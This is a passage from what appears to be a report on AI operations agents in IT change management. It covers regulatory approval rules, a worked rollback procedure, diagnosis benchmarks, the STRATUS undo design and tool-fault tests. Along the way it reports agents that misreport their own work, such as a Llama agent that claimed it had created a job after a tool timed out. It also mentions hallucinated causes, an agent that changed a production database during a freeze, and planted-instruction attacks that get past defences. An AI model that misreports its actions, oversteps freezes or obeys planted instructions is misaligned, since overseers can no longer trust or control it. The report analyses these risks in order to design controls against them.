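| PCI DSS 6.5 | Yes, by authorized parties | Separate roles for test and production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Through the company's own controls | Auditors usually expect one | Through the company's own controls | Through the company's own controls | Yes, as audit evidence |

### Software as requester and approver

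None of the rules in the table mentions AI as the requester or approver of a change, and none stops an agent from requesting one. Article 20 of the EU standards requires financial firms to uniquely identify the people and systems that access their information, so an agent at such a firm needs its own identity.

The rules are less clear on whether an agent may approve a change. Article 17 separates functions rather than people, and PCI DSS refers to authorized parties, so neither plainly excludes a program. NIST's dual authorization excludes one because it requires two qualified and accountable individuals. A program cannot be disciplined or sued, and if a change it approved goes wrong, the approval will be traced to whoever installed the program.

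For an L4 agent, which acts without a new human decision, the safest reading of the rules is that people approve the list of permitted actions and software only checks whether a given rollback is covered by it. ITIL explicitly permits this. For the EU standards, this reading is an interpretation, because Article 17 covers all changes and has no category for standard changes. A bank that relies on this interpretation should be able to show that the function that approved the list is independent of the team that runs the agent.

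Much of the newer guidance on agents is still in draft. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) announces a series that adapts SP 800-53 to AI, including a volume on single agents and groups of agents, with completion planned for 2027. In October 2026, NIST's project page still listed the agent volumes as proposed. The page had been renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a presidential order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.

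A second NIST project deals with the identity of agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published a draft concept paper, which drew over 600 formal responses according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and offers no finished guideline. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre.)

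NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two members of the project, gives the most concrete advice so far. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the person or system that operates it, with narrow permissions that expire quickly. Many users instead let an agent work under their own account. The log then attributes the agent's changes to the user, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them made a change. This would undermine Article 21 of the EU standards, which requires that users be identifiable at all times for the actions they perform.

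The post also warns against asking people for approval too often, because they get used to clicking "allow". One remedy it mentions is to have a person approve a "flight plan" for a set of agent actions. In the payment incident, the engineer might read one plan instead of four separate requests to switch off the retries in checkout, direct traffic to the healthy copies, return to the earlier release and switch the retries back on.

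### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual IT changes. Its strictest general duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. One high-risk category, in Annex III, covers AI that its maker intends as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud services, data centres, internet exchange points and the domain name system.

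Most operations agents probably fall outside this category. The act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or the health and safety of people and property, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. They exclude components that serve only cybersecurity. An agent that rolls back a payment release protects revenue and service availability, but one that controls a data centre's cooling or fire protection could qualify, since a mistake might damage the building or injure somebody.

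Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's advice. The article does not require a person to approve each action, although two people must confirm a remote biometric identification result, with some exceptions. An L4 agent for cooling could therefore comply without asking for approval each time, if a competent person could follow what it was doing and intervene soon enough. This would be hard to show if nobody was watching at night.

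These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III.

### One rollback from request to record

The rules leave much of the procedure to the organization. The payment incident shows what a sound procedure has to contain. Suppose release 4.12 is faulty, the previous release was 4.11, the change window is open from 02:00 to 05:00, and the agent finishes its diagnosis at 03:00. All the times and rates are invented.

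The agent first files a request under its own identity, giving the purpose, scope, timeline, expected outcome and fall-back listed in Article 17. The request should also include the evidence for the diagnosis, the exact command, and a measurable sign of success and of failure. For example, a program can check "Memory use on all ten copies stays below 70 percent for 30 minutes" without access to the agent's reasoning, whereas "Payments will recover" is too vague.

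The next step is to classify the change as standard, normal or emergency. The agent should not classify its own request, because a wrong label would let it skip approval. A small program with fixed rules can do this instead. It might treat a return to the previous release as a standard change if the current release did not alter the database and the previous one ran for at least a week without incident. Release 4.11 ran for only four days, so the rollback to it counts as a normal change and needs a person's approval.

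The calendar check has to consider when the change will end as well as when it will start. Let C be the closing time of the window, d the duration of the change, v the time needed to verify it and r the time needed to reverse it. The latest safe start S is then

S = C − (d + v + r)

The rollback takes 12 minutes, verification takes 30 because the leak builds up slowly, and reversing the rollback would take another 12. That adds up to 54 minutes, so the latest safe start is 04:06 for a window that closes at 05:00. A calendar that only checks whether the window is open would allow a start at 04:59.

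The engineer wakes up, reads the evidence and approves at 03:40. Her approval should only allow the payment service to be changed from 4.12 to 4.11 on these ten copies, once. Software can enforce this by computing a fingerprint of the command, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The deployment tool compares the fingerprint of the command it receives with that of the command she approved, and refuses to run it if they differ. The approval also needs an expiry time, in this case no later than 04:06.

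By 03:40 the evidence is 40 minutes old. Other engineers and automatic systems are also at work during an outage. If they change the payment service at random times, once every two hours on average, the probability of at least one change in 40 minutes is 1 − e^(−40/120), or about 28 percent. In ten minutes it would be 8 percent. A short expiry time reduces this risk but cannot remove it, so the procedure also needs a re-check just before execution.

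The re-check confirms that release 4.12 is still running, that the fault persists, that no other change is in progress, and that the window and the approval are still valid. The deployment tool is better suited to run it than the agent. In 2025, Yang and colleagues had prototype agents update existing virtual machines. The agents succeeded in 33 to 67 percent of attempts, depending on the interface, and some made more errors because they had to look up the current state first. Current models are much stronger, but comparing two version numbers doesn't require a model. The tool should also lock the service against other changes, since something could still change in the second between the check and the command.

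To make the change, the agent receives a credential that permits only the approved action and expires soon afterwards. The tool replaces one copy of the service, waits until the new copy handles payments normally, then replaces the other nine. It stops if the error rate passes a limit stated in the request.

A program other than the agent then checks whether the change produced the sign of success given in the request and whether it damaged anything else. CM-4, a neighbouring control in the NIST catalogue, requires some organizations to verify after a change that the security controls it affected still work. For example, a change that reinstalls an old release may leave the system without a recent security fix.

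Finally, the system records who or what requested, classified, approved and executed the change, along with the evidence and the times. Article 12 of the EU standards requires financial firms to log change management, protect the logs against tampering and synchronize their clocks with a reliable source. The agent should be able to add entries to this log but not edit or delete them. The log should also include rejected and expired requests, because they help the team estimate how often the agent is right.

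Most of these checks run outside the language model. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments that companies and research groups sent to NIST, reports broad support for this approach. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all asked for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Another filing cited attacks that got past defences against planted instructions more than 90 percent of the time. A deployment tool that refuses commands outside the change window is therefore a control in the sense of CM-5, while an instruction telling the agent to respect the window is not.

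### Cases to settle in advance

Suppose the rollback starts at 04:50 because nobody calculated the latest safe start, and the window closes at 05:00 with eight of the ten copies changed. The agent could stop, finish the rollback or undo it. Stopping leaves two releases running side by side, which is tolerable in this case but could corrupt data if the releases stored payments in different formats. The worst design withdraws the agent's credential as soon as the window closes, because this leaves the rollback half done and the agent unable to undo it.

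A better policy uses the window to limit only when a change may start, and names a point in each change after which finishing is safer than rolling back. The credential should stay valid until the change is finished or rolled back, and should be usable only for that work. The organization has to write this down beforehand because NIST describes change windows as meaning that changes occur only during specified times, so an auditor could treat any overrun as a violation. Article 17 also requires someone to be responsible for aborting a change.

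Suppose that at 03:20, while the agent's request is waiting, a colleague releases version 4.13, which fixes the leak. If the engineer had approved a "return to the previous release", the agent would now reinstall 4.12 and bring the leak back. Approving 4.11 by name would avoid this but would still remove the fix. The re-check should therefore fail, and the agent should file a new request if the leak persists.

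Memory use and traffic change every second, so requiring the system to be exactly as it was when the change was approved would invalidate every approval. The request should instead list the few facts on which the decision rests, such as the running release, the database format and the health of the copies. The approval lapses if any of these facts changes.

An agent should not be able to declare the emergency that lets it make a repair during a change freeze, because the freeze would then not restrict it. The declaration should come from the on-call engineer or from a fixed condition that people agreed on before the freeze began, such as more than a fifth of payments failing for ten minutes. The same agreement can list a few holding actions, such as switching off retries, that the agent may take at once. The deployment tool should also enforce the freeze, because at least one agent has changed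 a production database during a freeze that was stated only in its instructions.

European financial firms may approve emergency changes after making them. Article 17 requires independence for all changes, with no exception for urgent ones, so the person who assesses an emergency repair the next morning should not be the one who ordered it. The assessment also needs consequences, such as reversing the repair or correcting the emergency condition. A team should track the share of changes made as emergencies. If it rises from one in fifty to one in five without a matching rise in serious incidents, people or agents are using the emergency route to avoid the normal one.

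Finally, one agent might approve another's change. Separate accounts and names would satisfy a simple software check, but the two agents may run on the same model and read the same runbook, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose errors from the shared runbook make up 40 percent of all wrong actions, and the second agent catches only 10 percent of those but 90 percent of the rest. It then catches 58 percent of all wrong actions (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1). An attacker who plants an instruction in a log may also deceive both agents.

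A reviewer that catches 58 percent of wrong changes is still worth having if it answers within a minute. In the earlier example, an outage costs $500 a minute and a wrong change costs $200,000. Under the rule from the theory of acting and asking, the first agent should then consult the second unless it is at least 99.6 percent certain that its change is right. The second agent should serve as an additional filter, with the power to reject a change or send it to a person, but it should not give the approval that a rule requires. If it were the only approver, no one at the bank would have judged the change independently.

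An engineer who tells an agent to fix the payment service and then approves the agent's request has also approved her own change, even though the log shows two identities. If the agent's identity is bound to the person who operates it, as the NIST paper proposes, the deployment tool can detect this and send the request to someone else.

An agent may also change the rules themselves. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) studied agents in the automated pipelines that build, test and release software. They distinguish authority over single repairs, such as writing a patch or repeating a test, from authority over the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. None of the systems they examined could change the configuration, policies or gates without human approval, but they warn that an agent's authority may still grow in small steps that each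 look reasonable. For example, a team might let its agent adjust the error rate at which a release stops because the old limit caused false alarms. If the agent then raises the limit, releases that would have stopped go through without anyone approving them. An independent person should therefore always approve changes to the limits, the calendar and the list of permitted actions, even when only one number changes.

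### Whether approval prevents failures

All these procedures are based on the assumption that approval does some good. The best-known evidence against one form of it comes from DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that shares the abbreviation DORA with the EU act. *Accelerate* (2018), by the programme's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on four years of surveys with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organizations. The surveys measured how often a team released software, how long a change took to reach production, how quickly the team restored service after a failure and what share of its changes failed.

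The surveys also asked how teams approved changes. Some teams needed approval from an outside manager or board for every production change, some needed it only for high-risk changes, some relied on peer review, and some had no approval process. Outside approval was correlated with slower delivery and recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. Teams with peer review or no approval process performed better. Requiring outside approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with performance.

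In the programme's 2019 report on the state of DevOps, respondents whose organizations required formal outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group. The researchers found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. Performance was better where people clearly understood how to get a change approved.

Weekly board approval may make failures harder to diagnose because changes accumulate between meetings. A team that completes two changes a day will release about ten at once, and if the service then fails, engineers have ten changes to investigate instead of one. Board members also know the code less well than the people who wrote it, so they may catch few errors.

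The surveys cannot show that the boards cause the poor performance. A company may set up a board because its releases keep failing, or it may have old, fragile systems that make both boards and failures more likely. In an invented example, half of the teams have old systems and half have modern ones. Of the teams with old systems, 30 percent are low performers and 80 percent have a board. Of the teams with modern systems, 5 percent are low performers and 20 percent have a board. Boards have no effect on performance in either group. Even so, 25 percent of all teams with a board are low performers, 2.5 times the 10 percent among teams without one.

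The researchers used statistical models to test hypotheses they had formed beforehand, which gives some protection against chance findings but not this kind of error. The answers are self-reported, and people interested in DevOps were probably more likely to take part. The surveys also did not measure how severe the failures were, so a board that prevented one disaster a year but no small failures would hardly affect the share of failed changes.

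For agents, the finding is most useful for deciding who should review a change. It doesn't justify dropping review altogether, since teams with peer review were among the better ones. It also comes from changes that people wrote, often with a colleague who could recognize a mistake. An agent may propose many more changes than a team of engineers, which would make a weekly board even less practical. The board could still usefully decide which types of change go on the pre-approved list, because that decision is seldom urgent and benefits from several points of view.

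Auditors support approval because they need to know whether anyone could have made unauthorised changes to the software that produces the accounts. The surveys did not examine this reason, and a fraudulent change that works perfectly counts as a success on all four of the programme's measures. Requiring a second person makes such a change harder because the fraud then needs an accomplice or a careless approver. Under US auditing standards, an auditor who finds the controls over program changes effective may also rely on earlier tests of an automated calculation, if the auditor confirms that nobody has changed the calculation since.

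Auditors traditionally check approvals by sampling, which often misses rare violations. If 2 percent of an agent's changes lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. A deployment tool that blocks every unapproved change gives stronger assurance, if nobody can bypass it and the agent cannot reconfigure it. The auditor can then test the tool itself, and needs samples mainly to confirm that it was in use throughout the year.

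Such a tool also lets a company satisfy Article 17 without a board. An engineer from an independent team can review an agent's request within minutes, and the tool can enforce her decision. But the tool proves only that she approved the change. Unless the company also records what she opened and how long she took, the log won't show whether she approved it after two seconds or after ten minutes of reading.

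## Benchmarks: how well agents diagnose and repair faults

An engineer who approves a rollback after two seconds relies entirely on the agent's diagnosis. Whether that is reasonable depends on p, the probability that the proposed action is right. Most public evidence on p comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with known answers. Researchers usually build one by deliberately breaking a demonstration system, recording its telemetry and asking an agent what they broke. In about two years, the share of failures solved by the best published agents has risen from one in nine to almost eight in nine, but the tests behind these figures define a correct answer differently.

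### The first benchmarks

The 2025 benchmark OpenRCA contains 335 failures from three real systems (a bank, a telecom company and a marketplace), with over 68 gigabytes of telemetry. The model receives a question in plain language and has to work out when the failure began, which component caused it and why. If any of these answers is wrong, the model scores zero for that failure. The best early model solved 38 failures, or 11.34 percent.

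Later models do better on OpenRCA but have not mastered it. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, scores 34.9 percent according to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a page that tracks published scores. The page lists no other models, so others may have scored higher. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), OpenRCA stands out for how little its telemetry reveals, not for how much telemetry it contains. The paper also cites a study that ran five models on the full benchmark and sorted their failures into twelve types. The most common types persisted in the stronger models, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

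Two other early benchmarks let agents work on running systems. AIOpsLab combines injected faults with artificial customer traffic, so an agent can try a repair and researchers can see whether the service recovers. ITBench, from IBM, includes tasks in site reliability (finding and fixing faults), compliance with security rules, and control of cloud costs. Only the site-reliability tasks deal directly with incidents.

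### Scores in late 2026

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, uses RCAtlas, a collection of 90 cases from eight public datasets. An agent receives a list of components and the telemetry from before and during an incident. Its answer is correct if the first component it names is a root cause. In a typical case, a random guess would be correct about once in 29 attempts.

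To test whether an agent needs a hand-built investigation procedure, the researchers compared five published agents, whose programs fix part of the investigation in advance, with three simple harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the data and runs the model's commands. One harness sent the model a single package of evidence, another let it query the telemetry, and the third was Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which wrote its own analysis programs. On three mid-priced models, the simple harnesses found 65 to 77 percent of the causes on average, and the published agents found 16 to 53 percent. Statistical methods without a language model found 6 to 39 percent.

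An agent that follows a fixed procedure can miss the cause of a fault. In one case, a shop's inventory service had no running copies, so the system refused every request from the shopping cart to inventory. The cart raised many errors, while inventory raised none because it received no requests. All three simple harnesses correctly identified inventory as the cause, helped by a "connection refused" message that rose from 43 log lines to 609. Two published agents wrongly blamed the cart. One followed a procedure with no step for reading logs. The other inspected only the calls that each service received, so it could not detect a service that had stopped receiving them.

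Scores rose further with stronger models. Codex averaged 87.0 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol over three runs, and scored 86.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra and 85.6 percent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These scores differ by only about one case in ninety. The best single run, Sol with extra reasoning effort, scored 88.9 percent and took less than five minutes per case. Sol with the query tool scored 85.6 percent in 45 seconds per case, so an agent can finish its diagnosis before an engineer has logged in. Bi and colleagues did not test the strongest models from Anthropic or Google.

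A better model helped more than a longer investigation. When Codex ran on Sol instead of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, it looked at fewer components and scored 17.8 percentage points higher. Extra reasoning effort added only two to four points. The same agent can also answer the same case differently from one run to the next. With Luna, about a third of the cases were right in some of three runs and wrong in others. With Sol, this share was 7 to 8 percent. A team could run its agent three times and call a person whenever the answers differ, although this would not catch an error that the agent repeats in all three runs.

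Scores are much lower on ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench's site-reliability tasks by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The agent examines a recorded incident on the Kubernetes platform and must identify every component responsible. It gets no credit for the task if it misses one, and naming a wrong component also lowers its score. The leading models all scored below 50 percent when Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) appeared in May. In the newest results in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The benchmark had 59 tasks at launch, according to ConfigDeck, so the gap between the top two is about a third of one task.

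The results from RCAtlas and ITBench-AA are compatible. An agent with an 87 percent chance of finding any one responsible component would find all three in an incident only 66 percent of the time, if its errors were independent. RCAtlas incidents rarely require finding more than one, because the researchers removed those with several faults.

### The right service and the wrong mechanism

OpenRCA 2.0 grades several parts of each answer separately, using 500 cases from demonstration systems. In 76.0 percent of answers the agent named a correct service, in 61.5 percent it gave a causal path that the researchers could verify, and in 20.7 percent it identified the complete set of causes. At least 14.5 percent of answers therefore named a correct service without a verified path, which is about one in five of the answers that named a correct service.

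| Benchmark | What the agent has to find | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Time, component and reason | 335 failures | 11.34% at first, later 34.9% |
| RCAtlas | One responsible component | 90 cases | 88.9% in the best run |
| ITBench-AA | Every responsible component | 59 tasks | 56.2% for the best model |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | A correct service | 500 cases | 76.0% |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | The causal path | 500 cases | 61.5% |
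| OpenRCA 2.0 | The complete set of causes | 500 cases | 20.7% |

Other tests found the same gap. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration applications, an online boutique and a train-ticket service. The best of eleven models scored 0.78 for accuracy on the boutique and 0.68 on the ticket service. But in 33.1 percent of the boutique cases and 29.4 percent of the ticket cases, GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it. In ORCA-bench, a set of 1,079 on-call tasks, agents hallucinated causes in up to 40 percent of cases. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which up to 23.2 percent of a model's successful runs reached a correct program through chaotic or unchecked steps.

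Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations step by step. They marked the route by which each fault had spread and compared it with the agent's account, using two scores. One measures how well the agent identified the affected services, the other how well it identified the links between them:

link score = 2 × (correct links) / (links the agent gave + true links)

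Suppose the leak slows payments, payments slow checkout, and checkout slows the shop's home page. An agent correctly links payments to checkout, but then links payments directly to the home page. It has found all three services, so its service score is 1, but only one of its two links is correct, so its link score is 0.5. Lu and colleagues found that agents had more trouble with the links than with the services, even when they had named the source correctly.

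Many of the failed investigations came close to the correct diagnosis. In one, the agent reached the faulty service after 37 steps but did not look at that service's measurements, then went back to the symptom and named the affected service as the cause. Lu and colleagues trace the errors to agents overlooking evidence, misreading it or making claims without it. A prototype that checks for these errors during the investigation raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, the model and the dataset.

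The mechanism matters because it determines the repair. In the payment incident, RCAtlas would give the answer "payment service" full marks whatever the agent thought was wrong with the service. An agent that suspects a surge of customers will add copies of the service. The new copies run the same faulty release, so they leak too, and each opens its own connections to the payment database. If the database accepts 200 connections and each copy holds 15, the fourteenth copy exceeds the limit, and other programs that use the database start to fail.

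An agent that thinks the service has too little memory will double the limit. Response times recover, the leak takes twice as long to fill the memory, and the next failure may come after the change window has closed. This mistake is harder for a benchmark to detect than the surge theory. Grading the causal path would catch the surge theory, because a surge spreads from customers through checkout to payments, while the leak spreads in the opposite direction. But a leak and a memory limit that is too low produce the same path between services. To tell them apart, the agent has to check whether memory use levels off or keeps growing.

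Many studies grade an agent's diagnosis by comparing its wording with a reference text. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) warns that this can hide partly wrong diagnoses. For example, "payments ran out of memory after a surge" and "payments ran out of memory after a release" differ by one word but need different repairs.

The score for naming a component is therefore at best an upper limit on p. In the night-time example from the theory of acting and asking, the agent needed a p above 88.9 percent to act alone, and the best score on RCAtlas is also 88.9 percent. If an agent with that score got the mechanism right in 95 percent of the cases where it named the right component, p would be about 84 percent and it should ask. An average over 90 cases also does not show how likely the agent is to be right about a particular incident, which may be much easier or harder than average.

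### STRATUS: try a repair and undo it if it fails

A repair can succeed without a correct diagnosis. Engineers can move work away from a faulty machine, restart a program or reverse the latest change before they know what went wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that relies on this to repair cloud services without human approval. The system tries a repair, checks whether the service got worse, and if so undoes the repair and tries again.

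STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. The mitigation agent plans a repair and executes it, and the undo agent reverses it if necessary. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. To compare the service before and after a repair, STRATUS computes a severity μ:

μ = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service commitments) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

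The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, the mitigation agent records the state of the system. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures severity again. If severity (μ) is no higher than before, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

Chen and colleagues call the resulting guarantee "transactional no-regression", meaning that after any completed or reversed repair, severity is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the fault. They prove it by showing that no single step can leave severity above its starting level, so no sequence of steps can either. Reading does not change the system, STRATUS keeps a repair only if severity has not risen, and undoing a repair restores the earlier state.

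The guarantee does not cover what happens during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent installs a faulty software image, severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The other agents see only the severity before the installation and after the undo, but customers are affected by the increase in between.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. It repaired faults at a rate at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents, and the researchers credit much of this to its ability to undo and retry. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the absolute success rates are out of date. The guarantee should stay relevant longer because it depends on three assumptions rather than on the model's judgement, although ordinary operations can break each assumption.

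STRATUS assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. It enforces this with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents. Engineers, release pipelines and the programs that automatically add or remove copies of a service can all make changes during a repair. If STRATUS then undoes its repair, it could also remove a colleague's fix, such as release 4.13. It can also keep a useless repair because severity fell when someone else's change ended the outage.

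STRATUS also assumes faithful undo, meaning that reversing a repair restores the earlier state exactly. It refuses commands that have no matching undo and makes some others safe, for example by moving a file to backup storage when the agent asks to delete it. But an illustration in the paper lists deleting a pod, a running copy of a program, as reversible. Kubernetes can start an equivalent pod, but the contents of the old one's memory are lost, along with any payment it was processing. Software also cannot take back an email or a card charge, since even a refund leaves both transactions on the customer's statement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or systems outside the cloud.

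The last assumption is that the period of risk is bounded. The 20-command limit caps the number of steps in a repair, but not how long they take or how much of the system they affect. A single command can spend hours restructuring a database or send a new setting to every region at once. One wrong network command could even cut the undo agent off from the system it is supposed to restore.

The proof also doesn't cover the payment leak, because it assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, and a leak gets worse by itself. A restart might lower severity from 15 to 6, so STRATUS would keep the repair, but an hour later severity could be 20. Waiting an hour before deciding would reveal the mistake, but it would also keep the system locked during an outage.

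The severity measure also covers only what the team has chosen to track. If an agent switches off encryption between two services to speed up payments, no alert may fire and no service commitment is broken. The command is easy to reverse, severity does not rise, and the system keeps the change. A team that uses this design still needs a list of permitted actions, because undoing changes protects only against harm that the measure detects.

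### Injected faults and natural ones

Researchers inject faults so that they know the correct diagnosis, but the resulting incidents are often simpler than real ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) concludes that popular benchmarks are oversimplified and probably overstate how well diagnostic methods work. The paper's replacement benchmark contains 1,430 validated failures from 9,152 injections. Lu and colleagues drew their cases from this harder set and found that accuracy fell as the chain between cause and symptom grew longer.

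A careful test has to leave out many cases. For RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues examined 542 cases and kept 348 as suitable. They removed 69 because the period before the fault was not clean and 56 because they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. These rules are sensible for a fair test, but an on-call engineer cannot discard an incident because the system already had other problems. The researchers also excluded faults that began late in the period marked as abnormal. Natural faults do not always have a clear beginning. A memory leak may grow for days before the first alert, so data recorded before the incident may already contain the leak.

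Natural incidents can also have several causes that matter only in combination, such as the leak and checkout's automatic retries in the payment example. An agent that rolls back the release ends the outage but leaves in place the retry setting, which can amplify the next slowdown. This answer gets full marks on a benchmark with one correct component per case, whether or not the agent noticed the interaction.

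The scoring usually encourages guessing as well. In RCAtlas, an unanswered case scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an agent never gains by reporting that the evidence is insufficient. In an invented example with 100 incidents, one agent always answers and is right 87 times. Another answers 80 times, is right 78 times, and hands the remaining 20 incidents to a person. Under ordinary scoring, the first agent wins 87 to 78. But the second is much better for a team that intends to act on the diagnosis, because a wrong answer can lead to a harmful repair. If each wrong answer loses nine points, the first agent scores −30 and the second scores 60.

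Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on a scale that reflects these limits. Benchmark results can establish that one method is more accurate than another, but not how either behaves when failures occur naturally. Replaying past production incidents gives a more realistic mix of problems, but the people who compiled the records already knew how each incident ended. Only a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm establishes that an agent improves outcomes. Neither of the two surveyed systems with write authority had such evidence.

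Even the ranking of methods may not carry over to another system. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) chose the method with the best results across all systems but one, then tested it on the remaining system. It was the worse choice on up to 5 of 11 systems, in one case by 24.8 percentage points. A team choosing an agent should therefore test it on the team's own past incidents, including some where the telemetry was too poor to identify a cause and the correct response was to call an engineer.

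## Experiments on tools: what agents can see and change

Even with good telemetry, an agent may fail to find the cause of a problem because none of its tools can reach the data it needs, or because a tool returns an old figure that looks current. A tool is an interface through which an agent reads data or changes a system, so the choice of tools limits both what the agent can diagnose and what it can damage.

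### Six ways to lack a tool

The right response depends on why the tool is unavailable. The table gives an invented example of each case from the payment incident.

| Reason | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| No tool exists | An old settlement program shows its status only on an operator's screen | Ask a person to read the screen, naming the value it needs |
| Access is denied | The agent's account may not read the payment database | Report the missing permission and not look for a way around it |
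| The cloud provider holds the evidence | A fault in the provider's own machines may be slowing payments | Check the provider's status reports, ask its support staff and keep this cause on the list |
| Nobody recorded the data | Memory measurements for the payment service were switched off | Request new measurements, or report which causes it cannot rule out |
| The tool fails or returns stale data | The memory graph ends before the release | Retry a failed read, check the age of the data and consult a second source |
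| The tool can read but not write | The agent can see release 4.12 but cannot replace it | Prepare the exact rollback for someone who can run it |

Systems without an interface also exist outside old companies. Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, built an agent with a team at Microsoft. To diagnose some of the team's incidents, an engineer had to reproduce the error or log in to a device by hand. The agent could not easily do this, so the researchers gave it a tool for asking the engineer. The tool also helped when the team's articles omitted a database address, because the agent made little progress without asking.

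Customers see and control the least in serverless computing, where they supply the code and the cloud provider decides when and on which machine it runs. According to Zhao and colleagues, customers see little beyond call logs, running times, bills, triggers and quotas, and usually cannot restart a particular machine. An agent can still restore an earlier version of the code. But the command-line agents that Yang and colleagues tested on Azure could not see the provider's outages, and an agent with that limit may search the customer's software for a cause that lies elsewhere.

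Missing records can mislead an agent even when it has plenty of other data. A service with detailed measurements shows more apparent anomalies than one with hardly any, so the agent may suspect it merely because it is better measured. Zhao and colleagues recommend marking missing observations explicitly and logging every query, along with the hypothesis it tested and whether the returned data were complete. A reviewer can then tell whether a search found no errors in the data or the data never existed.

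### Agents with faulty tools

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested what agents do when a tool returns a faulty response. The software runs an agent with working tools and stores every tool response. It then repeats the task with one response changed, so that any new mistake can be traced to that fault. A third run adds a repair and injects the same fault.

The test has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Five agents attempted all of them, which gives 200 attempts for each family of four faults.

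| Family | Faults | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| The tool fails | Timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed data field | 184 of 200 |
| The data are bad | Outdated value, contradictory values, answer to a different question, empty result | 95 of 200 |
| The response is hostile or false | Planted instruction, malicious tool description, invented fact, request to send data out | 184 of 200 |

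The agents usually noticed error messages but accepted about half of the bad data. In one scenario, the task was to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion along with the year. Three of the five agents still presented the figure as current.

Empty results caused the most trouble, with 21 passes in 50 attempts. An agent should treat an empty result as missing information, not as evidence that nothing happened. If the payment logs fail to load, for example, an agent may see no memory errors and wrongly rule out a memory fault.

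The best agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 105 scenarios. In one of them, it had to create a file, but the system denied it write access. It checked the folder, read the files it could open and reported that it lacked permission to write, as an agent with read-only access should. The weakest agent, which ran on Llama 3.3, passed 77. When a tool for checking a job schedule timed out, it claimed that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job.

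Mazumder and Lia then tested repairs on the Llama agent. Automatically retrying failed calls raised its passes on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. Checking the structure of responses raised its passes on empty results from 1 to 4, and all the repairs together raised them to 7. No repair helped with outdated data, and the agent's passes there stayed at 3 or 4. Outdated data triggers no error and has the right format, so to catch it, the agent or its tools must compare the data's date with the date the task requires.

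The perfect score for retrying is too favourable because the software changes only one call, so the second attempt reaches a working tool. Retrying even worked after permission was refused, although a real system would refuse again. Retrying is also riskier for writes than for reads, because a command that times out may still have taken effect. An agent that repeats a restart command may restart the service twice, so it should check whether the first command took effect before trying again.

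Most of the models were well behind the best of 2026, and the tasks covered general subjects such as finance and geography. Each run contained only one fault, while a real outage can disable several tools at once. Small differences in the results are also unreliable. Without any repair, the Llama agent passed 8 of the 10 scenarios on sending data out in the main comparison and 7 in the repair test. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how a current operations agent would perform, but the large gap between visible failures and bad data is a good reason for teams to test for both.

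### Incident reports or a team's own tools

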